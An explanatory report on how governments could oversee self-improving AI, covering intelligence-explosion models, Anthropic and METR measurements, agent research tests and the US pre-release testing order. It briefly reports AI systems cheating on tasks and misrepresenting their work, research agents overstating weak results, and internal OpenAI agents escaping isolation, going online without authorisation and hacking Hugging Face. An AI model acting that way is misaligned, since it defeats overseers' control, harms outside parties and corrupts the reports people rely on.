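# Government AI regulators and the self-improvement of advanced AI systems

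## Self-improving AI and what regulating it would require

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of improving, with less and less need for people. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it became a practical matter for governments in 2026. By then the leading AI companies had handed most of their programming to AI systems, and one of them, Anthropic, had publicly warned that a closed loop might follow. In the same period, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were building up public bodies to oversee advanced AI. Much of that oversight concerns products released to the public, but a self-improvement loop would run inside a company, on models that nobody outside has seen.

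### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws usually define frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts that data well. This takes months in large data centres. In the next stage, often called post-training, people or programs score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can do the scoring because it can check whether an answer is right. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes much of the recent gain in both fields to this kind of training.

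The developer also runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. Before releasing the model to customers, and sometimes without ever releasing it, the developer deploys it internally, which means the company's own staff use it, including for AI research.

AI systems can now do part of the work at nearly every step of AI development. They propose research ideas, write and run experiments, and produce training data. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found algorithmic improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. OpenAI reports using agents to help train, evaluate and secure its future models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. The same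 systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve. People still set the direction of the research and decide what to release.

### Tools, automated research and the closed loop

A regulator has to distinguish between the use of AI tools, automated AI research and recursive self-improvement, which public discussion conflates. A researcher who asks a model to fix a bug or summarise a paper is using an AI tool. In automated AI research, AI systems do the coding, experiments and design work that produce new AI models. The degree of automation varies, and people may still choose the questions and check the results. Recursive self-improvement begins when the improved model takes over the work of improving the next one, and that model does the same in turn.

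The term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning, even within a single company's publicity. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to Anthropic's early signs that AI was speeding up AI research. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and added that "we are not there yet". Recursive self-improvement had therefore already begun in the first sense but not in the second. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

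Automating most of AI research could speed it up far less than automating all of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that if AI could do 95% of the tasks, human researchers would move to the remaining 5%, which would get about 20 times as much human effort as before. Research would go much faster, but if the remaining tasks are indispensable, the speed-up would be limited until AI could do those too. A rule that covered every use of AI tools would apply to most of the software industry, while one that waited until AI research was fully automated would take effect only after the fastest stage had started. Where to draw the line between these is a research question, which Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses.

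### Good's argument and a simple model of the loop

The idea of self-improving AI comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since these include designing machines, it could design better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The present debate starts from a weaker premise, that a system skilled only at AI research would be enough to start this cycle of improvement.

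Good's argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last and how long the next one would take. A simple model fills that gap with one number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Software quality here means everything that makes AI better on the same hardware. If r is 2, doubling the total effort doubles quality twice, a fourfold improvement. If r is 0.5, the total effort has to quadruple for quality to double once.

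Now let AI supply all of the effort, and assume that software twice as good does twice as much research per month. Each doubling of quality requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each one takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before it. The automated workforce is meanwhile twice as large. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the model gives:

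| r | Successive doubling times (months) | Improvement after 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | almost 6-fold | more than 64-fold |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 3-fold | 4-fold |

At r = 1 the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Taken literally, r = 2 gives infinite software quality after about 41 months, which is impossible, and r has to fall below 1 at some point as physical limits approach. The three cases are the same after one year and not very far apart after two. People can measure software quality only roughly, so the early differences would be hard to detect, which is a problem for anyone hoping to wait for clear evidence before acting.

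Forethought's best guess from historical data is that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for hardware that no longer grows. The second range is consistent with both an explosion and a fizzle. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but the 90% interval for one of them runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. They measure research effort by counting people who have published in the field, and they want targeted experiments because the data are so weak. Chan and colleagues put these central estimates into a slightly more general version of the model and assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In that model, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

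AI software could improve quickly even if its progress slows over time. Forethought works through a case where r is only 0.7 but the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

### The dispute over computing power

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that computing power is not a bottleneck. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. If a company had a million automated researchers but only enough chips for a hundred useful experiments, most of the researchers would be idle. How much this limits progress depends on how far better thinking can substitute for more experiments, for instance if researchers choose experiments more carefully or run them at a smaller scale.

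In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, using staff numbers, wages, chip prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can largely replace computing power, and a software-only intelligence explosion is plausible. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits progress unless new ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

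The estimated elasticity depends on how the input is measured. It is 2.58 when the input is raw computing power, but about zero when the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Better algorithms do not increase that number, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

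Both estimates are uncertain. They rest on only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, which could badly distort the results, especially the second. Still, if the first version were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result, but it did. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends mainly on whether small experiments reliably predict what works in very large models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed, and the companies hold most of the data that would settle the question.

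Factors other than chip supply could also slow self-improvement. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Some tasks may continue to need people. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, while greater efficiency yields more AI research from the same chips. Salvaggio questions the training signal that drives self-improvement, because training works well where a program can grade the answer, and a program can't grade tasks such as choosing a research question or recognising a dead end in this way.

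### Regulating release and regulating development

Release is the natural point for a regulator to intervene. It has a definite date, and by then the model is more or less finished and outsiders can test it. Release is also when most of the public is first exposed to the model's risks, and a company that wants to sell the product has a reason to cooperate. Food, drugs and aircraft all have some version of this checkpoint.

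Self-improvement happens before release. Suppose a company uses model A to build model B, uses B to build C, and sells only C. A regulator that examines releases sees only C. It learns nothing about B, which may have run for months with access to the company's code and computing clusters. By the time the regulator examines C, the company may already be using it to build D. Chan and colleagues write that real companies also use the relevant systems internally first, and could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing.

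AI systems can also cause harm before release, so a check at the point of sale can come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on roughly 1,200 internal agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Some of them coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

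Regulating development means attaching duties to training and internal deployment. The duties could be light, such as reporting, or heavy, such as licensing, under which a company may not train, use or release a model without prior government approval. Governments could also try pacing, which limits how fast AI capabilities or the inputs to them may grow. All of this is more burdensome than a check at release, because development doesn't happen on a single date, the rules also affect ordinary research, and regulators need access to a company's most valuable secrets. Chan and colleagues, who favour more oversight, warn that a badly drafted power could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

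### Four tests for a regulator

Whether a given public body could deal with self-improving AI comes down to four questions.

The first is **legal reach**, meaning whether the regulator's mandate covers training and internal deployment or begins only at release. Reach depends as much on what triggers the law as on its wording. Many laws apply above a fixed amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but better software lets developers train equally capable models with less. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every 4.5 months. At that rate, training a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in eighteen months, which is below both thresholds.

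**Visibility** is about what companies must tell the body, and when. A general duty to describe risks would not reveal a feedback loop. Chan and colleagues list more useful things to report: the share of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of efficiency gains, incidents involving internal systems, and how the company decides to widen a model's internal use. They would also have companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, which economists need to know to estimate r properly. They judge that existing mandatory reporting either covers internal AI research inadequately or does not specify which indicators to report.

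A regulator can make little use of information without the **technical capacity** to judge it. A company can truthfully report that AI wrote most of its code when its research has barely sped up, or report modest test scores when its staff hand over whole projects to AI. Recognising such cases requires people who understand AI research and can examine the company's internal models. A government can employ them directly or rely on external auditors, who check a developer's safety controls and report on them. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing reviewers inside AI companies, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

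The last test is whether the regulator has the **power to stop in time**. A later fine does not stop a training run, and a sales ban does not stop a company from using a model internally. The regulator needs authority to halt training or internal use, a way to check that the company has complied, and a procedure that takes less time than the gap between models. If progress reached ten times today's pace, a 90-day procedure would span about two and a half years of progress at the present rate. Chan and colleagues therefore want procedures ready in advance, including arrangements with data-centre operators for pausing specific AI research workloads. In a June 2026 statement reported by Scientific American, Anthropic also argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that safety research and social institutions can catch up.

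## How much of AI research AI now does, and whether outsiders can measure it

A government that wants to limit self-improvement, or just require a report once it passes some level, needs a way to measure it, but a few companies own nearly all of the raw data. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their own figures. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speedup was due to AI. All the figures show an increase, but they measure different things, and the ones that are easiest to collect are the least useful for judging the speed of research.

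### What the companies report

The most quoted figure is that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that go into production and that it can trace to Claude. Company leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code. If anything, the 80% is too low, because the tracing has gaps and people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand.

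The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast research is moving. Engineers who have AI write their code will ask for more of it, including code that wasn't worth writing by hand. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Staff surveys are one way to measure productivity directly. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was also doubtful. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic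 employees 4x more productive*, it proposed correcting such estimates for low-value work that nobody would have done without AI.

Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic used an earlier survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

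In September Anthropic made a more ambitious proposal in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, under which companies would publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

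*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own AI development work. Anthropic used a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. More than 90% of the work was rated at or above the level where people and AI collaborate, and none was rated fully autonomous.

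This is closer to what a regulator needs, because it covers research as a whole and distinguishes AI helping with the work from AI leading it. But Anthropic chose the records, drew up the categories and used its own model as both investigator and judge. The result also depends on how a company divides its work into tasks and how much weight it gives to each. And the share of tasks done by AI doesn't measure how fast research is moving. As the 95% example in the previous section showed, people move to whatever AI can't do, and those tasks then determine the speed of the research.

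*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that agent workdays per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold over five months of 2026. This growth rate doesn't show how much agent labour each researcher uses, since a rise from a tenth of a workday to just over one and a rise from ten workdays to 110 are both elevenfold. It also doesn't measure the quality of the agents' work. The figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of tasks.

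### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the speed of progress itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and published their findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Salvaggio's description of the report as commissioned by Anthropic is therefore misleading if it suggests a paid consultancy. METR did depend on Anthropic, however, because it saw only what the company agreed to show it.

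METR saw a good deal of Anthropic's internal information. In a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR lists data on pre-training and on reinforcement learning (the later stage in which the developer rewards high-scoring answers), the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

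The main measurement in the public report uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic may have understated its earlier figures, in which case 1.9 is too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. An index like this also assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as one gained in 2024, which nobody can check directly.

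Unreleased models make a large difference. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looked only at released models could see an unchanged trend apart from a single jump at Mythos. That reading no longer fits when internal models are included, and the most recent of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Drawing partly on evidence it could not publish, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

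It would be easy to misread the 80% as the share of Anthropic's research that AI does. Suppose the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2. The extra is 1, and AI accounts for about 0.8 of it. Without AI the rate would be about 1.2, so AI is responsible for 0.8 out of 2, or 40%, of current progress. The same calculation for METR's low and high values gives:

| New rate (old rate = 1) | Amount due to AI | Rate without AI | AI's share of current progress |
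|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 53% |

If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for only half of the increase, AI's share of current progress drops to 25%. But Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code in 2025, so the old rate included a little help from AI, which this calculation leaves out.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks that doubling overall progress requires speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. If compute normally supplies a third of the growth and algorithms two thirds, then doubling total growth while compute grows as before requires the contribution from algorithms to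 rise from two thirds to five thirds of the original total, or 2.5 times the old pace. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

Better algorithms in turn require both labour and chips for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips has not accelerated, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which is a factor of 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the increase in labour has to be very roughly tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up with internal models.

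The match is suggestive, but each step of the calculation rests on a convenient assumption. The formula for labour and chips sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, while Whitfill and Wu's two estimates were 2.58 and about zero. If it were near zero, no amount of extra labour would have doubled progress on the same chips. Still, the calculation shows how employees could honestly report tenfold gains while the company's models improved only twice as fast.

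Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But one year of faster progress fits a one-off gain from better tools about as well as it fits the start of a runaway loop. The two look much the same at first in the feedback model described earlier.

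### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Under the terms of the work, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's findings did depend on it. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

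Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of what makes AI research faster would help others speed up too. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

Much can depend on the private details, as a related dispute shows. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the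 speed-up from AI below twofold.

METR read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, it put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

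METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already passed it.

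A law with a threshold of 2 would run into the same problem. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the law would cover Anthropic if it applied once any part of the interval was above 2, but not yet if the whole interval had to be. The law would have to specify which rule applies and who makes the estimate. The company's own incentives are mixed, because a business about to sell shares benefits from looking fast, while one close to a safety threshold benefits from looking slower.

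### Tests in which AI fell short

If AI were close to doing research alone, it should be able to take a project from an open question to a publishable paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, further credit for experiments and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

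The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those of the original studies. They then tested their ideas on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours. AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

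The sample of two papers is small. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to have decided the outcome, and a further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of the failures. The more serious limitation is that companies now have stronger models than those tested. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on some of these newer models.

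Agents have done far better when the goal was clear. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 working hours, for roughly $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

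AI agents now have plenty of engineering skill, but it doesn't make up for poor judgement when they have to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, as in the NeurIPS experiment.

These results are consistent with METR's. The agents in these tests had to work without people, whereas METR measured a company whose staff choose the questions and throw out bad results. AI can double the speed of such a company without being able to replace its researchers.

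### Whether "recursive self-improvement" is the right term

Salvaggio thinks the term "self-improvement" overstates what is happening, and asks what the "self" is. Any improvement loop needs a signal that a change made things better. Where people step back, an automated check has to replace their judgement, and it works only for the task it was built for. No program can yet replace people in choosing research questions, so the system that improves is arguably Anthropic, including its staff, rather than Claude.

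Salvaggio doubts that adding more agents would help, because they are all copies with the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. Salvaggio compares this to placing a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker. Salvaggio also distrusts the measurements, because METR relied heavily on benchmarks whose answers a program can check, and developers train their models on this sort of task. Scores could therefore rise much faster than the models' ability to do research.

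Salvaggio has a good case about the term, and Anthropic agrees that the loop has not closed. METR also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. The best reply is that AI development can speed up a great deal without the loop closing. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If Claude takes over that routine work, each researcher can direct much more of it, even if Claude never learns to choose problems well.

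Anthropic also suggests that research judgement may be another skill that models will acquire, but its evidence for this is weaker. The company picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

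For a regulator, the argument about acceleration matters more than the one about the name. If METR is roughly right, a partial loop that still includes people has already doubled the pace at one company, and a rule that applied only to fully autonomous self-improvement would miss this. Salvaggio's doubts apply more strongly to forecasts that the acceleration will keep compounding. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and human judgement about research could become a bottleneck in the same way.

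### What a government would need to repeat the measurement

To repeat METR's work, a public body would first need dated benchmark scores for every large model a company has trained, released or not, going back to before AI contributed much to research. It would also need figures for training compute, experiments, staff and AI use over the same period, to separate the effect of AI from that of more chips or more people. All companies would have to use the same definitions.

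The body would also need to run its own tests, which requires access to companies' internal models. Companies could supply the sample of tasks behind a figure like Anthropic's 26%, and independent researchers could re-rate part of it. The body could design its own staff surveys and compare similar work done with and without AI. Tests of open-ended research would need a steady supply of unpublished questions, because agents could otherwise look up the answers or know them from training.

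Access by invitation is a weak basis for outside measurement because a company can refuse or withdraw it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could produce the unredacted report, but it would cover only one point in time. Regular measurement requires a standing legal right to the data, secure handling of trade secrets, and the freedom to publish conclusions without the company's approval.

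METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, assessing four companies twice a year would take only about five full-time staff. They would need to understand frontier research, though, and the companies would also like to hire such people.

A bigger problem is how long outside reviews take. At twice the old pace, as much progress happened in the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic as would previously have taken 22 weeks, and METR's review of the July models came out almost four months after the date it concerned. Permanent access would shorten the delay. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk teams have, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like the 26%. The plan is voluntary and covers only Anthropic, and a government would have to require the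 same of other companies.

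## US testing before release under Executive Order 14409

The US government has no standing right to collect the kind of data that METR saw at Anthropic. It relies on voluntary arrangements to test models shortly before their release. Until mid-2026 these ran mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department. In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a second process and gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

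### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurement methods. NIST is not a regulator, and companies are mostly free to ignore its guidance.

Congress allotted the institute up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. At $250,000 per person including overheads, the full amount would have paid for 40 staff and left nothing for computing. A staff of 40 is tiny compared with the companies' own, but METR's assessment of Anthropic took far fewer people.

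In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not make the testing public and did not cover other frontier developers. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but kept the institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus to national-security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and to assessing foreign models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the department announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

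This testing is voluntary for developers. CAISI cannot require them to submit a model, fix it, or delay its launch. Several bills in Congress, covered in a later section, would give CAISI new powers.

CAISI's position inside the government is also uncertain. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, describes NIST's team as a trusted resource for American AI companies and praises its published work on Chinese models. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June, a week after the new order, that the White House was reining in its AI-testing unit. The order does not mention CAISI, but it gives NIST's director a consulting role. The May draft did not include the Commerce Department in that consultation, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

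### What the order provides for

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Most of the order is about defending government networks. The part on new models is section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which takes up less than a page. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps protect civilian networks) 60 days to set up a process with White House officials and NIST. A model would go through it roughly as follows:

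1. A developer approaches the government about a model "under development".
2. The government runs "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", which in plain words is a secret test of how well the model can hack.
3. If the model passes a certain threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department.
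4. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public launch, which may come later. BGR reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

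Hacking is the only ability the order names as a reason for designating a model. The order does not mention biological weapons, models escaping human control or AI research. It has no compute threshold, so developers can't avoid it just by training more efficiently.

Every step is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of new models. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money, so the agencies have to pay for the testing from their existing budgets.

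### The unpublished framework

The order left the practical rules to a framework that the agencies would write with developers. On 3 August the White House said it had met its deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. The next day officials briefed invited companies but did not publish the framework's text.

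Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, although *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include them. Several officials from different parts of the administration conduct the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.

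Axios also reports that the framework limits employees' access to the model during the 30 days, but doesn't specify whose employees. The limit more likely applies to government staff than to the developer's, because the order calls for protections against leaks and insider threats when the government receives a model. If it applied to the developer's staff, it would restrict the developer's internal use of the model for a month.

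The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September for the text, the list of participating companies and the legal authority behind the arrangement (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus found them almost entirely redacted (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

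On 30 October the government refused to release anything further from four of its offices. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records, which includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. One exemption the government invoked for this document protects classified information. When Axios asked in August why the framework was secret, an official replied that the government need not broadcast things just because they are unclassified. The White House has still not published the framework.

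The secrecy could undermine the framework's purpose as well as public accountability. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer their models because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. These companies are most likely to be developers new to the frontier, whose safety practices the government knows least about.

### Whether the arrangement is licensing in practice

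Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes that the United States now has what amounts to a licensing system for frontier models. In the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the executive branch decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) lists basic facts that outsiders cannot establish, such as which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

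Conner's evidence is mostly from June and July. On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the controls as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The effect was much broader because Anthropic withdrew both models from the market altogether.

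Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch and changed the plan at the government's request. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026). The administration gave the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July, so its request delayed general access by at least 12 days.

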